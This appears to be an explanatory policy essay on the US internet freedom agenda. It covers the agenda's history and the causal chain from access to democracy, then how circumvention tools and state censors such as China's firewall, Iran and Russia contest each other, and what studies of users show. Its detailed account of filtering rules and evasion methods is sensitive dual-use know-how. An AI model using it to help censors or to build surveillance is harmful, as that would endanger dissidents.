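# Lessons from the internet freedom agenda for using AI leadership to promote democracy

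## What the internet freedom agenda was and how it was meant to work

The internet freedom agenda was the US policy of promoting an uncensored, lightly regulated global internet, partly in the hope of loosening authoritarian rule. It ran from the late 1990s to 2016, under Presidents Clinton, Bush and Obama. American officials pressed other governments not to interfere with the internet, paid for software that gets past state censorship, and urged American companies to resist censors' demands.

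### From trade policy to foreign policy

In *The Failure of Internet Freedom* (2018), the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith traces the agenda to two principles from Bill Clinton's second term. The first, which he calls commercial non-regulation, was that governments should keep taxes, customs duties and most other rules off internet business and leave any necessary governing to private non-profit bodies. The second, anti-censorship, was that American-style freedom of speech should hold on the global network. Anti-censorship began as part of trade policy and got less attention because officials expected censorship to fail on its own. Ira Magaziner, who ran internet policy for the White House, thought content control "effectively impossible", and Clinton joked in 2000 that China's attempt to control the internet was like nailing Jell-O to the wall.

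In 2005 Congress took up the case of a Chinese journalist who was sentenced to ten years in prison after a local Yahoo affiliate gave his email records to the authorities. In February 2006 Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice set up a Global Internet Freedom Task Force, accompanied by a $500,000 grant programme for anti-censorship technology. *Internet Freedom* (Fontaine and Rogers 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security, dates the agenda from this period rather than from the 1990s. The choice of start date depends on whether the policy is seen as a doctrine about markets and speech, which points to the 1990s, or as a programme of intervention, which points to the mid-2000s.

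Most of the agenda's publicity came from two speeches Hillary Clinton gave as secretary of state. In *Internet Freedom*, given in January 2010, Clinton (2010) added a "freedom to connect" to Franklin Roosevelt's four freedoms, meaning that governments should not stop people from connecting to the internet, to websites or to each other. She said her department was already working in more than 40 countries to help people whose governments had silenced them, and was funding new tools. In *Internet Rights and Wrongs*, given thirteen months later, just after mass protests had brought down Egypt's president, Clinton (2011) said that grants over the previous three years had totaled more than $20 million and promised over $25 million more that year. The money would go to many tools at once, so that a censor who defeated one would still face the others. She also predicted that governments restricting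 political speech would face a "dictator's dilemma" in which they must either lift the restrictions or suffer growing economic and political harm from keeping them.

Two parts of the US government spent the money: the State Department and the Broadcasting Board of Governors, which oversaw Voice of America and Radio Free Asia and was renamed the US Agency for Global Media in 2018. The State Department gave grants, trained activists and ran the diplomacy. Fontaine and Rogers report that more than 5,000 foreign activists and others had taken its internet training by 2011. The Board wanted to win back the audience it lost when censors blocked its stations' websites. In 2012 Radio Free Asia started the Open Technology Fund, which pays developers of open-source privacy and anti-censorship software and became a separate non-profit in 2019. Goldsmith estimates that the Obama administration spent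 at least $105 million on such programmes, which is a small sum for an eight-year attempt to change the politics of other countries.

Diplomats meanwhile tried to turn internet freedom from an American cause into an international norm. *Internet Freedom at a Crossroads* (MacKinnon, Wilson and Woolery, 2016) credits the United States with a leading role in a 2012 UN Human Rights Council resolution, which affirmed that people have the same rights online as offline. The paper, written for the incoming Trump administration, asked it to continue this work with the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments committed to the same principles.

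### Three instruments

People who argued about "internet freedom" were often arguing about different things, since the policy had three instruments that worked in different ways.

Circumvention tools are programs that let people reach sites or services their government blocks. Tor, Psiphon and Freegate were the best known around 2010. Ethan Zuckerman, then a researcher at Harvard's Berkman Center, explains the basic method in *Internet Freedom* (2010). The user contacts a computer that the censor has not yet blocked, and that computer fetches the blocked page and passes it back. These tools serve people who are already online and already want blocked material.

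Open platforms are services such as Twitter, Facebook and YouTube, on which anyone can publish and organise. Washington defended these platforms, though it had not built them. During the Iranian protests of June 2009, a State Department official asked Twitter to postpone maintenance that would have interrupted the service. Clinton urged American media companies to challenge foreign demands for censorship and surveillance. Platforms are politically valuable partly because most people use them for other things. Under what Zuckerman called the cute cat theory, a government can shut a tool that only dissidents use with few consequences, but blocking the site where everyone shares pictures of cats annoys millions of people who had no interest in politics. Engineers call the useful traffic that a censor loses this way collateral damage.

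Connectivity means getting people online or onto a mobile phone. Clinton defended it mostly on economic grounds, citing, for example, Kenyan farmers whose incomes rose by as much as 30 percent after they started using mobile banking. Authoritarian governments usually want connectivity too, so it is the easiest of the three to spread but also the hardest to use to achieve a particular political result.

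### The causal chain

Fontaine and Rogers distinguish freedom *of* the internet, the right to speak and meet online, from freedom *via* the internet, the hope that online freedom brings democracy offline. In public, officials said they were pursuing freedom of the internet, and Clinton's 2011 speech used the word "democracy" only once, in a passage about leaked cables. Yet the training and tools went largely to dissidents and democracy groups, and Fontaine and Rogers conclude that the central motive was to promote democracy. If the aim is to secure a right to uncensored access, the policy succeeds whenever someone gets access, but if the aim is democracy, access is only an early step in a causal chain and every later step has to work too. The early literature has an example for each step.

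1. **Supply.** Someone has to build a tool that works. Clay Shirky (2011), in *The Political Power of Social Media*, tells the story of Haystack, a program for Iranians that won praise in Washington and a US export licence. When security experts finally examined it, they found that it did not hide messages and could expose the people who sent them.
2. **Access.** People have to be able to get online. In Malaysia, according to Diamond (2010), in *Liberation Technology*, the share of the population using the internet rose from 15 percent in 2000 to 66 percent in 2009.
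3. **Use.** They have to choose political material over everything else on offer. Malaysiakini, an independent online newspaper that two journalists started with about $9,000, had some 2.5 million visitors a month by July 2008.
4. **Political information.** What they find has to tell them something that matters and that the state would rather hide. In 2003 a Guangzhou newspaper established that Sun Zhigang, a 27-year-old whom police had detained for lacking a residence permit, had died of a beating in custody. Websites across China carried the story.
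5. **Collective action.** Readers have to act together. In Manila in January 2001, Filipinos forwarded text messages telling each other to gather on a main avenue in black. Over a million people came within days, and President Estrada fell.
6. **Government response.** The movement has to survive what the state does next. Early on 28 January 2011 the Egyptian government cut off internet access for nearly the whole country, and it stayed off for five days.
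7. **Outcome.** Egypt's president resigned 18 days after the protests began. In Iran in 2009 the authorities arrested, tortured and shot at protesters until the protests ended, and the government stayed.

These cases come from five countries, and hardly any of them involves an American circumvention tool. Malaysians could read Malaysiakini without one because their government left the internet relatively free, the Sun story spread on Chinese websites, and protesters in Manila organized by ordinary text message. So the advocates' best early evidence supported open platforms and connectivity, while Congress was most eager to fund circumvention tools.

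The policy can fail because of a single unlikely step. If each of the seven steps has some probability of success, given that the earlier steps have succeeded, then the chance that all seven succeed is the product of those probabilities, which can't be larger than the smallest of them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that six steps each have a 90 percent chance of success and one has a 10 percent chance. The policy then works about 5 percent of the time. Making one of the likely steps certain raises that to about 6 percent, while doubling the chance of the unlikely one raises it to nearly 11 percent. Spending money on better software therefore does little if the main obstacle is that few people want political news, or that the police shoot protesters.

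The chain is a simplification. Movements can work around a failed step, as Egyptians did when they kept marching during the shutdown and organised with flyers and word of mouth. A government's response can also affect the earlier steps. Shirky notes that when Bahrain blocked Google Earth to hide an annotated map of land that the royal family had taken, far more Bahrainis heard about the map, and the government lifted the block after four days.

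### Optimists, a critic and a warning

Larry Diamond, a democracy scholar at Stanford, was more hopeful about the tools themselves than the other early writers. He defined "liberation technology" as any information and communication technology that can expand political, social and economic freedom. He saw democrats and dictators as competing in a technological race, and wanted rich democracies to subsidise circumvention tools, improve encryption and ban the export of filtering and surveillance equipment to repressive governments. He wrote that in Iran the internet was generating the awareness and organising capacity that would eventually bring autocracy down. But he also cited the printing press and the telegraph as warnings against such enthusiasm, and concluded that people, organisations and governments would decide the outcome.

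Shirky, who taught new media at New York University and is usually grouped with the optimists, was optimistic about the long run but critical of Washington's policy. He called the policy "instrumental", meaning that it aimed tools at particular regimes for quick results, and judged it "almost certainly wrong". He thought it overrated access to Western websites and underrated people's ability to talk to each other. His alternative, the "environmental" view, holds that democratic change follows the growth of a public sphere over years and decades, and that outsiders who try to steer the process tend to discredit the people they mean to help. He wanted the State Department to put private and social communication first, public speech second, and anti-censorship tools well behind both. He and Diamond plainly disagree on this point.

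Evgeny Morozov had spent about three years training bloggers and activists in the former Soviet Union before he turned against the idea. His book *The Net Delusion* criticizes cyber-utopianism, the refusal to admit that online communication has a downside, and internet-centrism, the habit of recasting every question about democratic change as a question about the internet. Slee (2011), in *Internet-Centrism 1 (of 3)*, takes internet-centrism to be the book's bigger target, because it makes policymakers lose sight of the country where the change is supposed to happen. In a talk recorded in Morozov and Myers (2011), *The Net Delusion*, Morozov says he supports promoting democracy in Iran, China and Russia but objects to the method. He argues that most people in authoritarian states go online to get away from politics, and that if they do protest and the government survives, it has their photographs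 and lists of friends. He also thought a state could escape the dictator's dilemma if it could tell users apart, since it might then let investment bankers read whatever they like and confine human rights activists to a few approved sites. Morozov thus doubted two steps in the chain, how people use the internet and how governments respond, and better circumvention tools do not fix these.

Zuckerman's warning carries particular weight because he studied circumvention tools professionally, partly on a State Department grant, and wanted the funding to continue. He wrote that "we can't circumvent our way around internet censorship". He estimated that carrying all the international traffic of China's 384 million internet users through relays would cost about $163 million a year in bandwidth alone, when senators were asking Clinton to spend $45 million. Goldsmith counts at least $105 million in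 spending for the whole Obama period. The main problem, though, was that circumvention tools open foreign websites, and Zuckerman and his colleagues estimated that roughly 95 percent of Chinese traffic never left the country. Such tools can't stop Chinese companies from deleting posts at home or help a publisher whose site attackers have knocked offline.

Zuckerman then asked what funders believed the internet would do, and found three unstated theories. The first is that people rise up once they learn what the state has suppressed, so funders should deliver news. The second is that people rise up once they can coordinate, so funders should provide tools that small trusted groups can use out of the government's sight. The third, which is close to Shirky's, is that a space for free discussion forms new leaders over many years, so any site where people can argue is worth keeping open. Zuckerman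 thought the first theory had a poor record, though it was the reason the broadcasters had begun paying for circumvention, and he conceded that the third works too slowly to test easily.

### The missing comparison

Several later writers, including Goldsmith, call the agenda a failure. In *Requiem for the Internet Freedom Strategy*, Fidler counts the worldwide decline of internet freedom among the signs that the strategy is in trouble. The decline shows that the hopes of the 1990s were wrong, but not what effect the policy had, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Suppose an index of online freedom falls from 60 to 50 while the policy runs. Those scores are consistent with the policy having raised the index by five points, if it would otherwise have fallen to 45, or lowered it by five, if it would otherwise have fallen to 55.

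Internet freedom could be expected to fall anyway, because governments had more to fear from the internet as more people came online. China was filtering incoming traffic by the mid-1990s, a decade before Rice's task force. American help also went mainly to people under repressive governments, so simply comparing countries that received it with those that did not would make even a useful policy look bad. And a programme of this size could have helped many people without changing the world average.

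Advocates face the same problem. Fontaine and Rogers thought it "virtually certain" that an American withdrawal would shift the online balance towards autocracies, but they could not observe that world either. They were more careful about Egypt, where the protests grew after the government cut the internet. That could mean the internet had mattered little, or that losing it drove angry people into the street.

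Better evidence of what access does than a worldwide score comes from places where some people had access and others lacked it for reasons unrelated to their politics. Morozov used one such case from before the internet. Western television reached about 80 percent of East German territory, and people in the rest were more politically active and applied for more exit visas. The two groups may have differed in other ways, and television, unlike the internet, does not let viewers reply.

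AI revives the question because some AI proposals again rely on a chain of steps leading from technology to political freedom. One is the entente strategy, proposed by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, in which a coalition of democracies would secure a lead in AI and share its benefits with countries that support the coalition.

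## How circumvention tools work and how censors block them

Supply, the first step in the causal chain, is a continuing contest between developers of circumvention tools and the governments that block them. Either side can change its methods within weeks, so whether a tool works depends on the month, the country and sometimes the internet provider.

### Four places to stop a request

Suppose a reader in Iran types the web address of a banned newspaper into a browser. The browser first looks up the newspaper's name in the domain name system, the internet's directory, to find the numerical address of its server. Then it contacts that address, sets up an encrypted connection and requests the page. A government that controls the network can interfere at each of these steps.

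A censor can supply a false answer when the browser looks up a site's name. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) reports that Iran's filters do this and send the reader to a block page inside the country. A censor can also discard all traffic to a listed server address, but large hosting companies keep many sites behind one address and move them around, so the block may hit the wrong sites. Even an encrypted connection can be blocked, because the browser normally sends the site's name unencrypted in the opening exchange, the handshake. Iran's filters read the name and, if it is on their list, forge a message that breaks off the connection.

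Newer web traffic often uses a protocol called QUIC, which also encrypts the handshake, but an observer can derive the key to the first packets from the packets themselves. *Exposing and Circumventing SNI-based QUIC Censorship of the Great Firewall of China* found that China has been decrypting these packets since 7 April 2024 to block particular sites. The decryption takes so much computing power that the filter becomes less effective under even moderate traffic.

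Finally, censors can use deep packet inspection to examine the pattern of the traffic, including the order and length of the messages and how random their contents are. Every major circumvention tool gets past the other three blocks by sending the request through a relay abroad, so the censor sees the relay's name and address instead of the destination's. The censor then has to find the relays, and traffic patterns can help identify them.

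### Relays, disguises and detection

A virtual private network (VPN) is the simplest kind of relay. It sends all of a user's traffic through an encrypted tunnel to a server outside the country. A censor can subscribe to the service, collect the server addresses and block them, or it can block the recognisable messages that common VPN protocols use to start a connection.

Tor sends traffic through several volunteer-run relays so that no single relay can identify both the user and what they are reading. Tor publishes its list of relays, which makes them easy to block, so it also has unlisted relays called bridges. China found a way to detect bridges by 2012. Its filters looked for an unusual list of encryption methods in the Tor handshake, and its machines then contacted the suspected server to see whether it would answer as a Tor bridge, a technique called active probing. *How the Great Firewall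 of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic* (Wu, Sippe and colleagues, 2023) describes how developers countered this by building servers that give a prober no identifiable response and by disguising the traffic itself. Some disguises imitate a permitted protocol. Others, including Tor's obfs4 and the proxy program Shadowsocks, encrypt every byte from the first so that there is no fixed pattern to recognise.

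Psiphon tries several ways of tunnelling and disguising traffic until one connects. A single organisation manages its proxy servers, so it can change Psiphon's methods quickly when censors change theirs.

Snowflake, which comes with Tor's browser, routes traffic through temporary proxies that volunteers abroad run by installing a browser extension. The user's program first contacts a matching server, called the broker, through a channel that is hard to block without disrupting other services. The broker pairs the user with a volunteer, and their computers connect using WebRTC, the technology behind video calls in web browsers. The volunteer's computer passes encrypted data, which it cannot read, to a Tor bridge. If the volunteer closes the browser, the user's program finds another volunteer and the download resumes. Bocovich, Breault and colleagues (2024), in *Snowflake, a censorship circumvention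 system using temporary WebRTC proxies*, counted about 140,000 proxy addresses a day, against some 1,900 traditional Tor bridges. They found that half the pool changed in about 20 hours, so a censor's list of addresses quickly goes out of date.

Censors have therefore looked for flaws in Snowflake's disguise. In December 2021, some Russian providers began blocking it by detecting a quirk in its WebRTC software's handshake. Researchers had published that quirk in 2020, but the developers had not yet corrected it. The developers needed a few weeks to find the cause and release a fix. *2026 March update* (Fifield, 2026) reports new blocking in Russia that apparently targets the same handshake. In April, the Tor Project (2026) responded by making standalone proxies vary their handshakes and mimic other software. Proxies running in volunteers' browsers did not need the change because Russia had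 not blocked them.

China also has a commercial market in relays, which sellers call "airports". Habib, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China*, subscribed to 35 of them. The customer connects to an entry point inside China, and the operator carries the traffic abroad, reportedly over leased private lines that avoid the congestion at the national firewall. Connections through airports were often faster than direct connections to uncensored sites. But users give personal details to unknown operators and pay through channels the government monitors, and the operators may censor traffic themselves. Of 15 airports tested, 12 blocked sites belonging to Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, and nine blocked overseas news outlets.

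### China's filter for random-looking traffic

On 6 November 2021, people in China reported that their Shadowsocks servers had stopped working. Earlier filters had used traffic analysis to identify suspected servers and then probed them, but the new filter blocked connections in real time without probing. Wu and colleagues worked out how it did this by sending each pattern of made-up data up to 25 times from rented servers in Beijing to servers in San Francisco and noting what got through.

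In one test they sent a single byte repeated 100 times, and did this for each of the 256 possible bytes. Forty of them triggered blocking. A byte has eight bits, each a one or a zero, and all forty had exactly four ones. Seventy bytes fit that description, but the other thirty stand for printable characters such as letters and digits. From this and similar tests the team concluded that China had not tried to define encrypted traffic at all. The filter let recognisably ordinary traffic through and blocked the rest. A connection survived if the first data packet from the user met any one of five conditions:

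- Its bytes averaged at most 3.4 ones, or at least 4.6. Random data averages about four.
- Its first six bytes were printable characters.
- More than half of its bytes were printable.
- It contained more than 20 printable bytes in a row.
- It began like HTTP or TLS, the standard protocols for plain and encrypted web traffic.

The team then ran these rules, without blocking anything, on 1.7 billion connections at the University of Colorado, where it expected almost no circumvention traffic. The rules would have cut off about 0.6 percent of them. When few connections go to proxies, even that rate can block more innocent connections than proxy connections. If, hypothetically, one in 1,000 connections went to a proxy, the filter would catch at most 1,000 proxy connections in a million and cut off about 6,000 innocent ones.

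China limited the damage by applying the filter only to address ranges of popular data centres, where people rent servers for proxies, and to only about 26 percent of connections to those addresses. Sampling still worked well against proxy users because they make many connections. If each connection has a 26 percent chance of triggering a block, ten connections have about a 95 percent chance of triggering at least one. Each block lasted up to three minutes.

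Once developers knew the blocking rules, they could easily evade them. A tool could start its first packet with six printable characters, or add enough ones or zeros to shift the average. Wu and colleagues sent the first fix to developers on 13 January 2022, and three tools had adopted it by the next day. It still worked in February 2023, though China could have defeated it by ignoring the first few bytes.

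In a later presentation, Wu and colleagues reported that this blocking stopped on 15 March 2023. It had begun two days before a major Communist Party meeting and ended two days after the close of the parliamentary session that re-elected Xi Jinping as president. This timing suggests that the authorities accept more disruption at sensitive moments, though two dates are weak evidence. By the time the blocking stopped, China had also begun blocking tools that use TLS. The 2021 rules therefore describe a past filter, and getting round them doesn't show that a tool works today.

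### The collateral damage rule

Much of this behaviour fits a simple rule: a government blocks a channel when, by its own estimate, the benefit of blocking exceeds the collateral damage. That damage includes political embarrassment as well as lost trade. The invented numbers below assume that the government gains $1 a day for each person it stops from evading censorship and loses $2 a day for each ordinary user it cuts off.

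| | Small proxy | Large cloud service |
|---|---:|---:|
| People evading censorship | 500 | 50,000 |
| Ordinary users of the same channel | 20 | 10,000,000 |
| Daily value of blocking | $500 | $50,000 |
| Daily collateral damage | $40 | $20,000,000 |
| Decision | Block | Leave open |

The government leaves the cloud service open even though it carries a hundred times as many evaders. It would block the service if mass protests led it to value stopping each evader at $500 instead of $1, because blocking would then be worth $25 million. It would also block the service if it bought a filter that stopped all the evaders while wrongly cutting off fewer than 0.25 percent of ordinary users. The damage would then fall below $50,000, which is what blocking is worth at $1 per evader. A disguise that protects a tool from a crude filter may therefore fail against a more precise one, even if the government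 wants to block the tool no more than before.

Russia's two attempts to block the messaging app Telegram fit this pattern. In 2018 Telegram kept moving between addresses at large cloud companies, and the censors blocked more than 18 million addresses trying to stop it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon To Stop Signal From Using Domain Fronting On Its Infrastructure*. They took down unrelated services and then gave up, as the independent Russian outlet Mediazona recounts in *Russia’s internet censorship in 2026* (2026). Russia has since installed inspection equipment that can recognise Telegram's traffic whatever address it uses. In early April 2026, Telegram's availability to Russians without a VPN fell to 5 percent, according to the Warsaw research institute OSW (2026). The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the equipment, because Russia was by then at war and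 probably also willing to accept more collateral damage.

Some governments care little if their blocking also disrupts legitimate traffic. Turkmenistan blocked common port numbers and large ranges of data-centre addresses, and these crude measures gave Snowflake's developers more trouble than the more precise filters of Russia and Iran. Bocovich and colleagues point out that breaking a few more things does little extra harm on a network that barely works.

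### Domain fronting and the companies in the middle

Domain fronting exploited censors' reluctance to block widely used sites. On some cloud services, a program could name one site in the visible part of the handshake, then request a different site on the same cloud once the connection was encrypted. A censor saw a visit to the first site and could stop it only by blocking that site for everyone.

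The encrypted messaging app Signal used this method through Google when Egypt, Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates blocked it, according to *A letter from Amazon* by Signal's co-founder Moxie Marlinspike (moxie0, 2018). To stop Signal, those governments would have had to block google.com, and for a year and a half none of them did. The method never worked in Iran because Google refused requests from there under its reading of American sanctions, even though the American government was also paying people to open such channels.

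In early 2018 campaigners pressed Google to stop blocking traffic from Iran. The campaign drew the attention of Google's leaders to domain fronting and, by Marlinspike's account, led them to ask whether they wanted to provide cover for sites that whole countries wished to block. About a month later Google gave Signal 30 days' notice that it would end the practice. Signal then prepared to disguise its traffic as visits to Souq.com, a shopping site owned by Amazon, but its code was public, and Amazon learned of the plan from online posts about it. Amazon threatened to suspend Signal's account and announced changes to stop domain fronting altogether. Marlinspike lamented that the censors had only needed to wait for the companies to end the practice themselves.

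Marlinspike was an injured party, and Amazon had a reasonable case. A government may block a site that is used as a front, and Amazon's terms required the site owner's permission. Companies also weigh the risks and benefits differently than activists do. In the invented example, a cloud company would risk losing ten million customers to help 50,000 people who may pay it nothing.

Other providers kept allowing fronting for a time. On 1 March 2024, the provider that Snowflake used by default for its first message stopped allowing it, and Snowflake's users and bandwidth immediately fell by about 30 percent. Snowflake recovers from such losses more easily than Signal could because it uses the costly channel only to exchange about 1,500 bytes each way with the broker, and it has alternatives, including an Amazon message service.

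Companies that run app stores also decide whether users can download circumvention tools. Mediazona reports that Apple has kept removing VPN apps from its Russian store at the censors' request. Apple argues that if it refused, it could lose the ability to distribute anything there, and that the American government itself had encouraged companies to keep communications services available to Russians.

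### Allowlists

The discussion so far has assumed that censors let traffic through unless they have a reason to block it. With an allowlist, they block everything except approved services or users. Traffic that resembles no known protocol is then always blocked. Traffic disguised as a video call is blocked too if its destination isn't on the list, as when it goes to a volunteer's laptop in Germany.

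An allowlist can permit only certain protocols or only certain destinations. Iran used a protocol allowlist among other measures during its war with Israel in June 2025, and Aceto and colleagues estimate that its international traffic fell by about 90 percent. Some circumvention still worked, since a tool could try to imitate a permitted protocol. Russia's list, introduced in September 2025 for use during mobile shutdowns, permits certain destinations. It began with 57 websites, including banks, state media, online shops and the state messenger Max. In *Apparently, a new wave of Tor blocking is underway in Russia*, a Tor Project forum discussion, one user wrote that since the allowlists arrived, Snowflake could no longer reach any of the addresses it uses for first contact. This is a single report, but the failure is to be expected, since Snowflake can't connect to a volunteer without first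 contact, even if volunteers are still available.

Russian providers have also reportedly cut off downloads after roughly 16 to 20 kilobytes when they come from content delivery networks, the companies that store copies of websites around the world (Xynou, *Russia blocked Telegram*). That is enough to begin a connection but too little to load most modern pages.

When a censor allows connections only to approved destinations, even a user with well-disguised traffic needs a relay inside an approved service, a privileged connection that someone is willing to share, or a route that avoids the national network, such as a satellite terminal.

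An allowlist hurts the state that imposes it by blocking useful services that the state forgot to list or could not list. During Russia's mobile shutdowns, according to Mediazona, people could not order taxis, bus-tracking apps stopped working, and most shops in Bryansk stopped taking cards. Central Moscow lost mobile internet for nearly three weeks in March 2026. Officials later added a taxi service and a weather app to the list, and a government manual proposed a separate allowlist for company VPNs. Each addition reduces the damage but creates another possible route past the block. Domestic services reduce the damage without opening a route abroad, so a country with its own search engine, shops and messenger can run an allowlist with less disruption than one that depends on foreign services.

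### Automated evasion and detection

People used to find ways around a filter by hand. Geneva, a program that researchers at the University of Maryland introduced in 2019, automates the search with a genetic algorithm. It combines four basic operations, which duplicate, alter, split or drop packets. It tries random combinations against a real censor, keeps those that get a forbidden request through, changes and recombines them, and tries again. One method of the kind it found sends a fake "connection closed" message that expires after reaching the filter but before reaching the website. The filter stops monitoring the connection, which stays open because the website never receives the message. Geneva can run on the user's computer without a relay, but it can't help when the censor discards everything sent to the site's address, and it doesn't hide who the user is.

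Censors could use machine learning to recognise tools by the size and timing of their packets. Researchers have built such classifiers for Snowflake, and Bocovich and colleagues review several. As with China's 0.6 percent, even a small error rate means that most of what the filter blocks is ordinary traffic, because circumvention traffic is rare. One group improved on earlier classifiers but still found its own too imprecise for realistic use. Bocovich and colleagues, who build Snowflake and so have a stake in the answer, say that real censors prefer simple, exact rules. The evidence mostly supports them, since the filters that researchers have analysed in China, Russia and Iran relied on site names, handshake quirks and counts of bits. In May 2023 a user reported slowdowns in China triggered by packet size and timing, which may be an exception, but the developers' own tests did not reproduce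 them.

AI that writes and tests code may matter sooner than AI that classifies traffic. Snowflake's developers left known weaknesses unfixed for lack of time, and in 2022 Iran blocked many of their users through a flaw for which they had written a fix but not yet enabled it. Coding systems could help developers find and fix such flaws faster, but censors could use the same systems to search a tool's public code for others. Faster coding also would not make people in censored countries install updates sooner, and the wait for them to do so is what delayed recovery in Iran.

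### Haystack

A tool can also fail in a way its users don't notice. After Iran's disputed election of June 2009, the San Francisco programmer Austin Heap created Haystack, the program for Iranians that Washington licensed in 2010. He promised it would hide users' requests inside innocent-looking web traffic. *The Guardian* named him innovator of the year and *Newsweek* profiled him, but he kept the code secret because he said publishing it would help the Iranian authorities, so no independent expert had checked whether the program worked as he claimed.

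In September 2010, after Evgeny Morozov and others publicly questioned the claims made for Haystack, Jacob Appelbaum of the Tor Project and other specialists examined a copy and found that it could expose its users. Heap halted the trial and told the testers to stop using the program, and its lead developer resigned. Only a small number of Iranians had taken part. The flaw put them in more danger than a failure to connect would have, because people who wrongly believe their messages are hidden have no reason to be careful and may write things that lead to prison. Users could see whether a page loaded, but neither they nor the journalists and officials who praised Haystack could see whether the police were reading the messages.

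Snowflake's designers assume instead that the censor will download the program, pose as a user and study every connection it makes. They publish their code and try to make blocking burdensome even for someone who has read it. Publishing has drawbacks, as Signal found when Amazon learned of its plans, but it lets outsiders find a fault like Haystack's before anyone relies on the tool for their safety.

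## Who uses circumvention tools and what uncensored access changes

The political effect of a working circumvention tool depends on whether people want it and what they do with uncensored access. Most of the published evidence consists of user numbers, because counting connections is much easier than learning what people read.

### Counting users

In 2010 the Berkman Center estimated how many people used circumvention tools worldwide, using operators' own figures for tools such as Tor, a survey of VPN companies, and advertising data for simple web proxies. *How many people jump the Great Firewall?* (Zuckerman 2010) put the total at no more than 19 million people a month, or about 3 percent of the 562 million internet users in countries that filter heavily. The real share was probably lower, because simple web proxies accounted for 15 million of the 19 million. Their operators preferred to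 serve American students opening Facebook on school networks, who were more likely than Iranians to click on English-language advertisements. Zuckerman offered the figures only as order-of-magnitude estimates.

Some groups used circumvention tools far more than others. The Berkman Center's *International Bloggers and Internet Control*, a survey of bloggers with political and international interests, reports that 79 percent of respondents in countries that filter the internet heavily used the tools at least occasionally. A tool with few users can therefore matter to a movement if its users include the people who write and organise.

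Zuckerman saw two possible reasons why so few other people used the tools. People might not know the tools existed, in which case translation and publicity would help. Or they might know but not care much, because the censored internet already gave them plenty to do. He had seen estimates of 50,000 to 100,000 Twitter users in China, while the Chinese company Sina claimed 20 million for its microblogging service. Sina's users may never have heard of Twitter, or they may have preferred the site where their friends were.

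The number of users has since grown. The Open Technology Fund's April 2024 announcement *OTF increases funding for circumvention tools to support 46 million monthly users* reports that the tools the fund supports had 9 million monthly users in 2021 and regularly served 40 million by then. The US Agency for Global Media later reported as many as 46 million for fiscal 2024, a figure Hogg (2026) cited in *Renewing Support for the Open Technology Fund* when asking Congress for more money.

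The Fund puts the cost at about $0.07 per user per month. For 46 million users, that is nearly $39 million a year, close to the Fund's entire budget of $43.5 million (Open Technology Fund, 2024). The Fund also pays for research and secure messaging, so either 46 million was a peak or other funding, such as $17.7 million from the State Department, covered part of the cost.

These counts leave out most of what a funder would want to know. A monthly user may have connected only once, and a person with two tools may count twice. Some users would have found another tool if the Fund had not paid for theirs. User numbers also rise when a government blocks another popular site, so growth since 2021 may partly reflect worse censorship. Above all, the counts do not show what people use the tools for. In a commentary for RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, the Berkman researchers admitted they did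 not know for sure. Hogg wants a larger budget for the Fund, but also wants Congress to require a public report on the measurable outcomes of such programmes.

### A free tool for students in Beijing

Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, which the *American Economic Review* published the following year, tested what happens when a good tool costs nothing. In November 2015 they recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two universities in Beijing, most of them at one of the most elite and liberal in China. They set aside the 331 who already used a circumvention tool and divided the other 1,476 at random into four groups:

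- 185 students received nothing.
- 328 received encouragement to read foreign news, but no tool.
- 313 received a free 18-month subscription to a circumvention tool.
- 650 received both the tool and the encouragement.

The premium tool normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up. The encouragement lasted four months. For the first two, newsletters described blocked sites such as the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. For the next two, students could earn $2.50 in each of four quizzes by finding an answer on that edition's front page. The students knew that the service logged their browsing of foreign sites, which the researchers could see only under anonymous numbers. Surveys followed after six and 18 months, and 1,372 students completed the last one.

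Free access alone had very little effect. Only 55 percent of the students activated the tool, while 86 percent of those who won a free video-streaming account through the same messages activated the account within a week. Active users of the tool spent about 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, but only about 11 seconds of that on the *New York Times*.

The newsletters also had little effect, but the quizzes led students to read more. Students who had both the encouragement and an activated tool increased their reading of the *New York Times* to 5.6 minutes a week, and most of the increase lasted after the payments stopped. They read more when Chinese media had left out more of the news. The students' reading time was 157 percent above its average in the week when the Panama Papers revealed the offshore holdings of politicians' families.

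Applied to 1,000 students in each group, the measured rates give these results:

| | Free tool only | Free tool and encouragement |
|---|---:|---:|
| Students who activated the tool | 546 | 682 |
| Students who kept using it actively | 396 | 455 |
| Average weekly minutes on the *New York Times*, across all 1,000 | 0.5 | 3.9 |

Fewer than 5 percent of the 396 active users in the first column visited foreign news sites more than twice a week, so fewer than 20 out of 1,000 were regular readers. If only one in 20 of the Open Technology Fund's users were a regular reader, its monthly cost of $0.07 per user would be $1.40 per regular reader. That is still cheap, but 40 million users would include only two million regular readers. The real share could be higher, because the Fund's users looked for a tool themselves, whereas the students got theirs in a lottery.

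Fear does not seem to have been the main obstacle. A payment of $2.50 would hardly persuade someone who expected trouble from the police, and many students used the tool for pornography even though they knew it kept logs. Chen and Yang think the students had underestimated how much foreign news would tell them. Once they had read some, they trusted it more and were willing to pay more for access. When the free subscription ended, 23 percent of the encouraged group paid to renew it. Habit could also explain some of this, and the experiment was not designed to separate habit from the students' new view of foreign news.

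Reading foreign news changed what the students knew and thought. Those with both the tool and the encouragement answered about 0.9 more questions correctly on a seven-question quiz about censored events, none of which the newsletters had covered. They also rated their trust in the central government 1.6 points lower on a ten-point scale. Encouragement without the tool changed almost nothing, so the students were probably not just saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

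Students who received the combined treatment did not always become more accurate. They expected the Shanghai stock index to end 2017 at about 3,046, while students without the treatment expected about 3,363. The index ended at 3,307. Foreign news also does not always turn readers against their government. Chen and Yang cite work by Haifeng Huang and Yao-Yuan Yeh in which selected foreign articles about other societies may have made Chinese readers think better of China, at least for a while.

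The clearest change in the students' plans was that more intended to apply to graduate schools abroad. About 35 percent of students who received the combined treatment planned to do so, compared with 21 percent of those who did not. The treated students also talked about politics more but were no more likely to report joining protests. This is an awkward result for a policy meant to build democratic movements, since some of the people it persuades may move away.

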